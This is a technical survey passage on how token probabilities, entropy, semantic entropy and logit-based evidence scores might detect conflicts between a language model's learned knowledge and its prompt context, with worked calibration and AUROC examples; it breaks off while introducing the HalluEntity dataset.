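# Token-level uncertainty as a signal of knowledge conflicts in language models

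## Conflicts between what a model learned and what it reads

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can draw on two sources to answer a factual question. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and holds in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Context is the text in the prompt, such as a user's message, a pasted report, or pages that a search tool fetches before the model answers. Using fetched pages this way is called retrieval-augmented generation.

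What a model learned in training can conflict with the text it is given. *UniKnow* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user asking who the president of the United States is when the model's training points to Biden and the retrieved page names Trump. Before the model outputs a name, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the conflict might split that probability between the two names instead of concentrating it on one. Measures of this spread are called token-level uncertainty. If conflicts do have this effect, a system could detect them from numbers the model already computes, without looking up any facts. Whether they do depends largely on what counts as a conflict, and on what the signal is used for.

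### Three kinds of conflict

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual classification. In a context-memory conflict, such as the president case, the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. In an inter-context conflict, parts of the context contradict each other, as when two retrieved pages give different dates for the same event. In an intra-memory conflict, the parametric knowledge contradicts itself, which shows when a model gives different answers to rephrased versions of the same question. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) defines intra-memory conflict by its cause, contradictory versions of a fact in the training data.

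Research has covered the three kinds of conflict unevenly. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier studies of intra-memory conflict. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) assembled 5,781 samples of six types to study documents that contradict each other, and found a consistent bias towards evidence that came earlier in tests on seven models. Conflicts between context and memory have been studied by far the most and are the main subject here. "Knowledge conflict" without a qualifier therefore means that the context supports a different answer from the one the model gives without that context.

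Xu and colleagues trace such conflicts to two main causes: changes in the world since training and misinformation that someone has put into the context. The model should usually follow the context in the first case and should not in the second, though the contradiction may look the same in the prompt.

### How experimenters make a conflict

In the basic method, the experimenter asks a model a question with no context and records its closed-book answer, then asks again with a context that supports a different answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, added checks to both steps. They asked each model for an answer and the background behind it, and discarded replies of "unknown". They kept wrong answers, since models store false beliefs in their weights just as they do true ones. They then used a separate classifier to remove any text that did not support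 its intended answer. Finally, they showed each model its own background text and asked the question again. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities in Wikidata, between 2.3% and 16.6% of the answers changed, depending on the model. They dropped those items because the model's belief was apparently not firm.

The harder choice is how to produce the contradicting text. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) swaps names, for example replacing every "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage on the First World War. No other word changes, so a change in the output must come from the name, but the passage becomes less coherent. Human graders judged 98% of the original passages fluent, against 84% after a swap with another answer of the same type from the dataset. A bigger problem than grammar is that the rest of the text can still support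 the original answer. Xie and colleagues cite a swapped sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", which is weak evidence that it favors what it learned over what it reads, because half the sentence still points to Washington.

Their alternative was to have ChatGPT write a fluent false passage from scratch. This removes the clues left by editing, so a model that resists the passage is not reacting to a botched edit. But the false passage differs from a true one in length, wording and detail as well as in its answer, and any of these differences could shift the token probabilities. Both methods are still in use. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) takes 400 examples from a dataset of each type.

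A third approach changes the answer by varying amounts. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) multiplies numerical answers by ten factors from 0.1 to 10, shifts years by up to a century, and alters names to three different degrees, so that Bob Green becomes Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. Because the question stays fixed while the distance from the truth varies, experimenters can measure the point at which models stop accepting the document. Distance is only a proxy for plausibility, which *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) varies directly. For example, it might contradict a model's belief about what made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos by attributing them to the planet's gravity or to an alien dance party.

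The fourth design pairs one question with a right and a wrong context. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) used yes/no health questions, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss. Each question appears in five conditions: no document, the correct one, the incorrect one, and both together in either order. Comparing these conditions isolates the effects of the context's correctness and of the correct document's position in the prompt. According to *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), the documents are real web pages that assessors had labelled for an earlier series of evaluations on health misinformation. Using real pages makes the test more realistic but less controlled, since they range from 23 words to more than 30,000. The dataset's 920 instances come from only 81 distinct questions, so they amount to far fewer than 920 independent tests.

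The wording of the prompt is also part of how a conflict is constructed. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) presented the same false sentences to the same models in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence in 99.1% of cases when the sentence preceded the question, and in 85.1% when the model had already given its own answer in an earlier turn. The exact figures deserve some caution because this is a single-author preprint, but the comparison is clean.

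### When a mismatch is not a conflict

A model will answer almost any question, including questions about facts it never learned. If it guesses a name and the passage gives a different one, the passage hasn't contradicted anything the model learned. Kim and colleagues criticize many methods for treating any such mismatch as a conflict. Their own test draws ten closed-book answers to each question. It counts seven or more correct answers as knowledge and no correct answers as ignorance, and it excludes everything in between. Oddly, it classes a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times as ignorant, even though the model has a firm belief. Sun and colleagues instead count a belief only if it is stable, meaning that the model takes the same side across several phrasings of the question and rejects the opposing answer. They regard the result as a lower bound on what the model believes.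 Under either rule, whether there is a conflict depends on both the passage and the model, so a dataset built for one model needs to be filtered again for another.

Suppose a model doesn't know who produced a film and spreads its probability over twenty names. If a page then gives one name, most of the probability shifts to it and uncertainty falls sharply. Including such cases in a set labelled "conflict" would make it look as if contradiction made models more certain. Contradiction can also wrongly appear to make models less certain, because adding any text to a prompt may shift the probabilities. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) controls for this with a matched prompt that has the same question and the same number of passages but no conflict.

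### Three questions for one signal

Longpre and colleagues ran an early check of whether conflict lowers a model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives the answer it outputs. They compared each original passage with its name-swapped twin. Confidence was higher on the original in 74.2% of cases for questions the model had trained on, and in 64.1% for new questions whose answers had not occurred in training, where 50% would mean no effect. They suggested that a system might therefore decline to answer when its confidence is low. A deployed system, however, sees one passage and has no unaltered twin to compare it with. The suggestion also slides from one question to another. A signal might indicate whether there is a conflict, which source is right, or whether the answer is correct, and success at one of these does not carry over to the others. For a question with a single true answer,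 there are four possible situations:

| | Context right | Context wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** (closed-book) | No conflict. Both sources are right, and so is the answer from either. | Conflict. Memory is right. The answer is correct only if the model keeps to its own. |
| **Model wrong** (closed-book) | Conflict. The context is right. The answer is correct only if the model adopts it. | Conflict only if the two wrong answers differ. Neither source is right, and the answer from either is wrong. |

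Wu and colleagues name the errors in the two mixed cells. In context bias, a model that had the right answer adopts a wrong one from the context. In prior bias, the model keeps its wrong answer even though the context is right. In the bottom-right cell, both the model and the context are wrong. If they give the same wrong answer, even a perfect conflict detector would not flag the error, because there is no conflict. This is always the case with yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer.

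One of their examples shows that detecting a conflict does not establish which source is right. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory; the reference value is 30 mg. The researchers then showed it documents giving 3, 12, 30, 45 and 300 mg. A perfect conflict detector would flag all five, since they all contradict the model's answer, but only the 30 mg document is correct. The model kept its answer of 20 mg when shown 3, 12 and 300 mg, and adopted the document's figure when shown 30 and 45 mg, so it was right once in five cases. Neither always trusting the document nor always trusting the model's memory would have been a reliable rule.

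The experimenter decides which answer counts as correct. In the name-swapping experiments, the answer key follows the passage, so "Taiwan" is scored as right and "Germany" as wrong, whereas in *ClashEval* the key is the true value. Sun and colleagues make correctness depend explicitly on the task by putting the same contradiction into several tasks, some of which call for the passage's answer, some for the model's own, and some for both. A claim that low confidence predicts errors therefore means little unless the reader knows whether an error is a false answer or one that departs from the passage.

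Within a single response, a model can also detect a conflict without rejecting the context's answer. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning and found that flagging a conflict was associated with keeping the parametric answer. But some responses, most visibly from the Gemini and Qwen models, noted the conflict and still adopted the context's answer.

### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

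Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. A model that gives 100 answers at 0.8 confidence is well calibrated at that level if 80 are right, and overconfident if 60 are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses this into one number. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

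ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and 45 are correct, its accuracy on them is 0.75, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. If it gives another 40 answers with a confidence of 0.6 and 26 are correct, its accuracy on those is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. A low ECE over a mixed set of questions can hide poor calibration on the ones with a conflict. For example, a model might answer 100 questions with a confidence of 0.8 each, and get 48 of the 50 without a conflict right but only 32 of the 50 with one. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 and its ECE is zero, but its accuracy under conflict is 0.64, so it is overconfident there by 0.16.

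AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking instead. It is the chance that a score places a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. "Positive" means whatever one is trying to detect, and that is where the three questions return. Consider five invented prompts, each with an uncertainty score:

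| Prompt | Uncertainty | Conflict? | Answer wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | no |
| B | 0.6 | yes | no |
| C | 0.5 | no | yes |
| D | 0.2 | yes | yes |
| E | 0.1 | no | no |

Pairing each conflict prompt with each prompt without a conflict gives six pairs. The conflict prompt has the higher score in five of them (D against C is the exception), so the AUROC for detecting conflicts is 5/6, or 0.83. The same scores give an AUROC of 0.33 for detecting wrong answers, which is worse than chance, because the wrong answer scores higher than the correct one in only two of six pairs.

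A model can also do well on ECE and poorly on AUROC. If it gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the confidences don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Halving every confidence would change the ECE but not the AUROC.

AUROC also doesn't reflect how common the positive cases are, so results on artificial datasets may make a detector look more useful than it would be in practice. Augenstein reports that knowledge conflicts are rare in text retrieved by real searches, and that synthetic data exaggerates their effect. Suppose 20 prompts in 1,000 contain a conflict, and a threshold catches 80% of them while also flagging 10% of the rest. The detector would raise 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so about six in seven alarms would be false.

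## Uncertainty scores computed from logits

Prompts A to E used invented uncertainty scores. Real scores come from the last step of a model's computation, which turns a hidden state (a vector computed from the text so far) into a probability for every possible next token.

### From logits to probabilities

A model holds a vector for each token in its vocabulary, the token's output embedding. The dot product of that vector, eᵢ, with the hidden state, h, is the token's logit:

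zᵢ = eᵢ · h

Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed total. The softmax function exponentiates each one and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Z, where Z = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The log-probability of token i is its logit minus a normalizing term: log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Z. Since log Z is the same for every token, only differences between logits affect the probabilities. A token whose logit exceeds another's by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable, whether the two logits are 3 and 2 or 103 and 102.

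An undated blog post, *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, reports the probabilities that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, gave for the height of Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia. A 2016 survey lowered the figure from 1,622 to 1,611 metres, but some websites still give the old one. Given the prompt "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is", the model continued with "1" and "," as separate tokens. For the next token, it gave "611" a probability of 75.29%, "622" 23.68% and "613" 0.13%. That makes "611" 3.18 times as probable as "622", so its logit must be higher by ln 3.18, or 1.16.

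The prompt contains no height, so both numbers come from training. This makes the conflict intra-memory, and it is easy to measure because the two answers differ in only one token.

### Scores for a single token

Token entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the vocabulary:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, 1 bit when two tokens have half each, and log₂ n bits when n tokens have equal shares. In the mountain example, "611" contributes 0.31 bits and "622" contributes 0.49. Counting the remaining 1.03% as one token adds 0.07, for a total of 0.87 bits.

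Three simpler scores use only one or two of the probabilities:

| Score | Formula | Value for the mountain |
|---|---|---|
| Top-token probability | largest pᵢ | 0.753 |
| Margin | largest pᵢ − second largest pᵢ | 0.516 |
| Surprisal of a token | −log₂ pᵢ | 0.41 bits for "611", 2.08 bits for "622" |

Surprisal describes one token, and entropy is the average surprisal of every token in the vocabulary, weighted by probability. An experimenter can also compute the surprisal of a token that the model did not output, such as the answer in a retrieved document.

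These scores react differently to a conflict. If a model divides its probability equally between two answers, the margin is 0 and the entropy is 1 bit. If it doesn't know the answer and spreads its probability evenly over twenty names, the margin is also 0, but the entropy is 4.3 bits. If one name has a probability of 0.5 and ten others have 0.05 each, the top-token probability is the same as in the two-way split, but the margin is 0.45 and the entropy is 2.7 bits. When two single-token answers hold all the probability, the entropy is at most 1 bit, so very high entropy points to something other than such a conflict.

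### Scores for a whole answer

Most answers take more than one token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so long answers score lower than short ones even when the model has no doubt about their content. Length normalisation corrects for this by averaging the logarithms:

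P_norm = exp[(1/n) Σₜ ln pₜ]

Length-normalised probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so adding high-probability tokens can raise it without reducing the uncertainty about the answer. Suppose a model gives a height as "1,611", with a probability of 0.99 each for "1" and "," and 0.753 for "611". The answer then has a probability of 0.74 and a length-normalised probability of 0.90. If the model puts the same number in a sentence with eight more tokens at 0.99 each, the plain probability falls to 0.68 and the normalised one rises to 0.97.

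Semantic entropy works on meanings instead of tokens. As Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence*, describe it, the method groups sampled answers that mean the same and computes the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ_c P(c) log₂ P(c)

where P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c, which a user can estimate from how often they occur. Suppose that ten samples contain "1,611 metres" four times, "1611 m" three times, "about 1,611 metres" once and "1,622 metres" twice. Treating them as four different strings gives an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping them by meaning leaves two groups, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and an entropy of 0.72 bits. The price is extra computation: in their own comparison, Ma and colleagues drew ten answers per question and ran a second model to decide which ones matched.

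Each of these scores describes the output for a single prompt. Comparing the outputs for two prompts, for example with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a separate technique.

### What distorts the scores

An uncertainty score depends on which token one measures. Both heights of Mount Bartle Frere begin with "1" and ",", so entropy at the start of the number does not reflect the conflict. Entropy rises at the third token and then falls again, because the output by then matches only one height. The right token to measure also depends on how the model splits words. Ma and colleagues note that "Barack" starts with the token "Bar", and that Llama 3 splits "positive" into "pos" and "itive". If two candidate names share their first token, a score measured there will miss the disagreement.

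Most tokens in a long response have little to do with whether the answer is true. Ma and colleagues measured how well token entropy from Llama 2 13B identified wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Using the most uncertain token in each response gave an AUROC of 0.57, averaging the 25 most uncertain tokens gave 0.73, and averaging all of them gave 0.69. Changing which tokens were used therefore affected the result more than switching to a different uncertainty score often does.

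Token entropy is also inflated when a model can word the same answer in several ways. When a Llama 2 model was asked where the observable universe is heading, its leading continuations included "heat death", "Heat Death" and "the heat death". These mean the same thing, but token entropy counts their first tokens as separate outcomes.

Temperature is a setting that divides every logit by a number T before the softmax:

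pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If we leave out the small remainder, "611" and "622" have probabilities of 76% and 24% at T = 1, with an entropy of 0.79 bits. At T = 0.5, the probabilities are 91% and 9% and the entropy is 0.44 bits. At T = 2, they are 64% and 36%, and the entropy is 0.94 bits. At a temperature of zero, the model always outputs "611". Temperature changes these scores even though the model's weights and logits stay the same, so scores from different systems are comparable only if they are computed at the same temperature.

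Many interfaces return only the most probable tokens, so the user must decide how to treat the remaining probability. The figure of 0.79 bits above comes from rescaling the two leading probabilities to sum to 1. Counting the remainder as one token gave 0.87 bits, and spreading it evenly over 100,000 tokens would give 1.04. The choice matters little here, but it would matter more for a model that puts much of its probability outside the returned tokens.

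Interfaces that return numbers usually return log-probabilities. The blog post, like much informal writing, calls these "logits", but the softmax has already subtracted log Z from them. Its author could get them for the newer GPT-4o only through OpenAI's API. GPT-4o assigned a probability of 99.3% to "611" and 0.7% to "622", an entropy of about 0.06 bits. In 500 runs at a temperature of 1, it answered 1,611 in 494 runs and 1,622 in six, close to what the probabilities predict.

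The author then put a sentence unrelated to mountains before the question: "There is $1,622 in my bank account." GPT-4o assigned a probability of 67.9% to "622" and 32.1% to "611". The entropy rose from 0.06 to 0.91 bits, and the preferred answer changed. This is a single prompt, but it shows why experiments on knowledge conflicts need a matched prompt without a conflict.

High entropy can even be correct. A fair die has six equally likely results, so a model asked to roll one should have an entropy of 2.58 bits. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney and Wails, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat on ten prompts of this kind. Every answer was a possible result, but the token probabilities and entropies consistently differed from the theoretical values. A token probability is the chance that the model will output that token, so whether it also matches the probability of a real-world event has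 to be measured.

### Separating doubt about facts from doubt about wording

Semantic entropy accounts for differences in wording by sampling whole answers. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Token Contradiction*, try to account for them at each token of a single answer. One of their examples is a response that gives a price of $1,699. The candidates after "$1," include "699" and "499", which contradict each other, while the candidates after "$1,699 with" include "an" and "the", which do not. Token entropy is the same for an even split between either pair, but only the split over the price suggests that the model may have its facts wrong.

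The method takes the most probable candidates at each position, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and gives every pair of candidates a score wᵢⱼ from 0 (contradictory) to 1 (compatible). Earlier methods run a separate language model to judge each pair. Dentan and colleagues instead use Wikipedia to list the few tokens that most often appear directly before or after each token. Tokens with the same neighbours can usually replace each other, as "699" and "499" can, so a large overlap between their lists produces a low score. If one token is the beginning of another, the pair scores 1, because the model can still output the rest at the next step.

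These scores form a matrix A. Subtracting A from the diagonal matrix D of its row sums gives L = D − A, and from this follows a "heat kernel":

κ = exp(−τL)

The name comes from physics. The matrix κ describes how heat would spread over a network in which compatible tokens have strong links, with τ as the time allowed. The method combines κ with Π, the diagonal matrix of the candidates' probabilities, and scales the result so that its diagonal adds up to 1:

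M = Π^½ κ Π^½ ÷ trace(Π^½ κ Π^½)

The final score is the entropy of the eigenvalues of M, −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ. If all the candidates contradict each other, no heat spreads, so M equals Π and the score is ordinary token entropy. If they are compatible, the links partly merge them and the score falls.

In the mountain example, the score stays at 0.79 bits if the two heights, "611" and "622", count as fully contradictory. If they counted as fully compatible, it would fall only to 0.74, with τ at the recommended value of 0.3 and no other candidates in the matrix. With eight more compatible candidates of negligible probability, it would fall to 0.52. The reduction for compatible alternatives therefore depends on how many candidates the user includes, as well as on their meanings.

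Dentan and colleagues tested the score on 9,359 claims from 698 responses by 16 models in English, French, German and Spanish. They focused on the claims each method scored as most uncertain, up to the point where it had identified 20% of the false ones. Average precision, roughly the share of flagged claims that were false, was 0.78 for their score and 0.69 for CCP, which uses a separate model to judge contradictions. CCP was better at ranking the full set of claims, but it needed far more computing. It took 46% of the time needed to generate the text, running on a GPU, while their score took 5.6% on a CPU.

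Plain entropy accounts for most of the combined score's performance. The area under the precision–recall curve was 0.476 for the combined score, 0.452 for the probabilities alone and 0.404 for the contradiction scores alone. The researchers chose their best settings on the same 698 responses, though the combined score's advantage persisted on a larger set without human labels.

The word-counting shortcut could mistake synonyms for rival facts, since both can be interchangeable tokens. Dentan and colleagues tested 100 pairs of synonyms, which did score as more compatible than merely related words. But a pair's score doesn't depend on the question. "Barack" and "Abraham" probably have similar neighbours on Wikipedia, and they contradict each other as answers to "Who was president in 1863?" but not to "Name a president." The tests also covered only false claims, and Dentan and colleagues deliberately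 left out responses that contradict their prompt, so the results don't directly show whether the method detects conflicts between context and memory.

### The case for raw logits

Ma and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model to name a president of the United States. Many names would be correct, so the probability was spread among them and none received more than 0.377. When they asked where the universe will end up, which physics has not settled, the most likely continuation received 0.828. Entropy was 2.03 for the question about presidents and 0.68 for the one about the universe, so using high entropy as a warning of possible error would have flagged the president answer instead of the universe answer.

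Ma and colleagues argue that the softmax discards information about how much evidence a model has collected. One question might appear three times in the training data, with a different answer each time, and another 3,000 times, with the same three-way split. The model's probabilities could be identical in the two cases, although it has far more evidence about the second question. In their view, the logits still carry this information because training raises the logit of a suitable token each time it occurs, so the size of the logits measures the amount of evidence.

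To measure it, they treat logits as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities. Its parameters work much like counts. After 3 draws from a bag of colored balls, the proportions in the bag could be almost anything; after 3,000 draws they are nearly certain. The method takes the K largest logits as the counts α₁ to α_K, with α₀ as their sum, and computes two quantities:

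AU = −Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) × [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

EU = K ÷ Σₖ (αₖ + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. AU stands for aleatoric uncertainty: how evenly the evidence is divided among the candidates. EU stands for epistemic uncertainty: how little evidence there is in total. Together they distinguish four states that a single probability merges into two:

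| | Much evidence (low EU) | Little evidence (high EU) |
|---|---|---|
| **One candidate leads** (low AU) | The model knows the answer. | The model has a suggestion but little knowledge. |
| **Several candidates** (high AU) | The model knows several valid answers. | The model does not know. |

The president example belongs in the bottom-left cell and the universe example in the top-right one. Ma and colleagues combine the two uncertainties into a single measure of a token's reliability, −AU × EU, which is lowest when both are high. They score a whole response by averaging this measure over its least reliable tokens.

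One experiment used tweets that can express several emotions. The model named the most probable emotion and then either added its second choice or stopped, gaining a point if the second was correct and losing one if it was wrong. When this decision was based on EU, the Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters scored 86.2%, compared with 74.9% using entropy. The gain over the best alternative was smaller for the other five models, and only 1.6 percentage points for the smallest Llama 3 model.

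The other experiment tested whether the reliability score identifies wrong answers on TruthfulQA. Across six Llama models, its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for entropy and 0.49 to 0.63 for semantic entropy. These figures depend on the grading method. The main test counted an answer as correct if its automatically measured similarity to the reference answer exceeded 0.5. When Ma and colleagues had a language model grade the answers instead, the reliability score's AUROC fell to between 0.57 and 0.66. Its lead over the best alternative shrank to at most 4.3 points, and on the largest Llama 2 model a version of semantic entropy matched it.

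The choice of tokens matters here as well. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the score led entropy by 0.80 to 0.73 when both used the 25 least reliable tokens, the best of seven settings the researchers tried. When both used every token, it led by 0.691 to 0.688. Neither experiment added a context that contradicted the model, so these results don't show how evidence scores behave under a misleading context.

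### The constant-shift objection

The standard training loss, cross-entropy, does not depend on the overall level of the logits, which is a basic mathematical objection to reading evidence from that level. Adding the same number a to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax by exp(a), and the factor cancels, so the token probabilities stay the same. Cross-entropy is the surprisal of the correct next token, so it does not change either. Its gradient with respect to the logit of token i is pᵢ − yᵢ, where pᵢ is the token's probability and yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. These gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary, so the loss does not push the common level up or down.

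Ma and colleagues raise the point themselves with the logits (20, 18) and (30, 28), which both yield probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Their formulas, however, give an EU of 0.050 for the lower pair and 0.033 for the higher one. For (2, 0), which yields the same probabilities, EU is 0.5, ten times as high as for (20, 18). The formulas do not work for (−5, −7), because a Dirichlet distribution cannot have negative counts. Adding the same number to both logits also changes AU, which depends on each logit's share of their sum. For (20, 18), the shares are 53% and 47%, so AU is almost at its maximum although the model would choose the leading token 88% of the time.

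Whether this matters in practice depends on how far real logits shift. Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, measured the average logit at each position for several small language models on Wikipedia text. The table gives the 99th percentile of its absolute size, along with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

| Model | Size of the shift | Perplexity, with or without the shift |
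|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 264 | 42.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 8.5 | 25.43 |
| Pythia-160M | 757 | 41.68 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.7 | 17.42 |

Subtracting the shift from the logits did not change any of the perplexities. The two larger models predict text better and have far smaller shifts, so the logit level certainly can't be used to compare how much different models know.

The loss doesn't set the average logit. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, attribute its level to the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. As a side effect, the common optimizer Adam moves all the output embeddings in the same direction, which shifts the average logit. In models of 16 to 221 million parameters, the average logit drifted far from zero when the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment, was high, even though the training data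 stayed the same. Subtracting the average embedding after every step kept the average logit at zero without changing the probabilities, the loss or the gradients.

Very large logits can make training unstable because computers round large numbers more coarsely. Stollenwerk and colleagues give the example of one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The leading token should have a probability of 0.142, but if the computer rounds its logit to 128, it gets 0.091. Many developers therefore control the level on purpose. Google's Gemma 2 squeezes every logit into the range from −30 to 30. Other models, among them PaLM and the OLMo series, add a penalty called z-loss to the training loss:

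z-loss = λ (log Z)²

Unlike cross-entropy, the penalty on log Z changes when a constant is added to every logit, so training with it fixes the overall level of the logits. This level is unrelated to evidence, because the penalty pulls log Z towards zero at every position, for familiar and unfamiliar questions alike. Since log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Z, each logit is then close to the log-probability of its token. The logits therefore contain almost no information beyond the probabilities, and because nearly all of them are negative, the Dirichlet formulas cannot use them without modification.

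Ma and colleagues reply that the objection holds only for a finished model, and that gradient descent does constrain the logits during training. They prove that, as long as the correct token is among the K largest logits, an update never lowers their sum. The proof assumes that training can adjust each logit independently, but in a real model the logits all depend on shared weights. Even under that assumption, the proof doesn't answer the objection, because the same algebra gives a change of exactly zero for the sum over the whole vocabulary. The top logits therefore rise only because the others fall, which changes the differences between logits, and the softmax preserves those differences.

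They also concede that their method fails for distilled models, which lose the evidence in their logits because they learn to reproduce a larger model's output probabilities. But ordinary training has the same limitation, since cross-entropy also depends on the logits only through the probabilities.

These objections do not invalidate the experimental gains, which have at least two possible explanations. The common shift is the dot product of the average output embedding with the hidden state, so it varies between positions within a model and might be higher where the model has more knowledge. The Dirichlet formulas may also combine the differences between logits more usefully than entropy does. A full list of log-probabilities preserves those differences, including their overall scale, which some neurons adjust just before the output. It lacks only log Z, the single number needed to recover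 the logits. A test could subtract the average logit at every position, add the same constant everywhere to keep the counts positive, and repeat the TruthfulQA experiment. If the advantage over entropy disappeared, the common shift would carry real information in these models. If the advantage remained, log-probabilities alone would provide the same benefit, as long as the interface returned them for the whole vocabulary.

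## How well token probabilities predict errors without a conflict

When a prompt contains only a question, no document can contradict the model, so an uncertainty score can only be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. How well it does this is the baseline for judging results on prompts that do contain a conflict. If a score does barely better than chance without a conflict, a weak result with one may have nothing to do with the conflict.

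### Short factual answers

Token probabilities do best on factual questions with short answers. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, measured them at a single position, the first token that carries content, skipping punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". They took the 100 most probable tokens there, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, computed the entropy H, and turned it into a confidence score:

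φ = 1 − H ÷ log 100

The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 tokens are equally likely. An even split between two tokens gives 0.85, and an even split among twenty gives 0.35.

Their main comparison was with repeated sampling. For each question, they drew ten more answers at a temperature of 0.7, had a second model group them by meaning, and counted how many agreed with the original answer. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 questions from PopQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The table gives the average AUROC over the three models for telling correct answers from wrong ones:

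| Score | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.705 | 0.695 |

The first-token score's lead over sampling was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so the two are best treated as tied, although the first-token score takes about one eleventh of the compute for generation. Combining the two scores raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, so the first token's distribution already contains most of the information that sampling provides, at least for these questions.

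The score misses any doubt between answers that share their first token, as with the two heights of Mount Bartle Frere. Even on suitable questions, an overall AUROC of 0.82 means that when a wrong answer is paired with a right one, the wrong answer looks more certain about 18% of the time. Gabriel and Wang warn that the score can't be expected to catch errors that the model rates as highly probable.

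### Differences between subjects and models

Multiple-choice tests remove the problem of wording, since the answer is just the number of an option. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, measured token entropy on MMLU-Pro, about 12,000 questions in 14 subject categories, most with ten options. Their headline result comes from Microsoft's Phi-4: entropy identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 in biology but only 0.55 in mathematics. The other models complicate the picture:

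| | Phi-4 | Mistral 24B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| History | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| All subjects | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Sychev and colleagues attribute the gap to how much reasoning a question requires. This is plausible, because a model that outputs only an option number cannot write out a calculation. But they also had a large Mistral model label whether each question required reasoning, and the AUROC was only 0.03 to 0.07 lower on those that did. Entropy also did poorly in history, which depends mostly on recall. The choice of model made a bigger difference. Entropy from Qwen 72B worked as well in mathematics as entropy from Phi-4 did in biology, so one model's AUROC is a poor guide to another's.

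### False details in longer text

A biography makes dozens of claims, so a warning is useful only if it shows which ones are false. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) built the HalluEntity dataset from 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They split the biographies into 18,785 short units, such as a date, a place or a job title, and labelled 15% of them as hallucinated, meaning false or unsupported. They then ran the biographies through 17 open models and averaged each model's token uncertainty scores within each unit.

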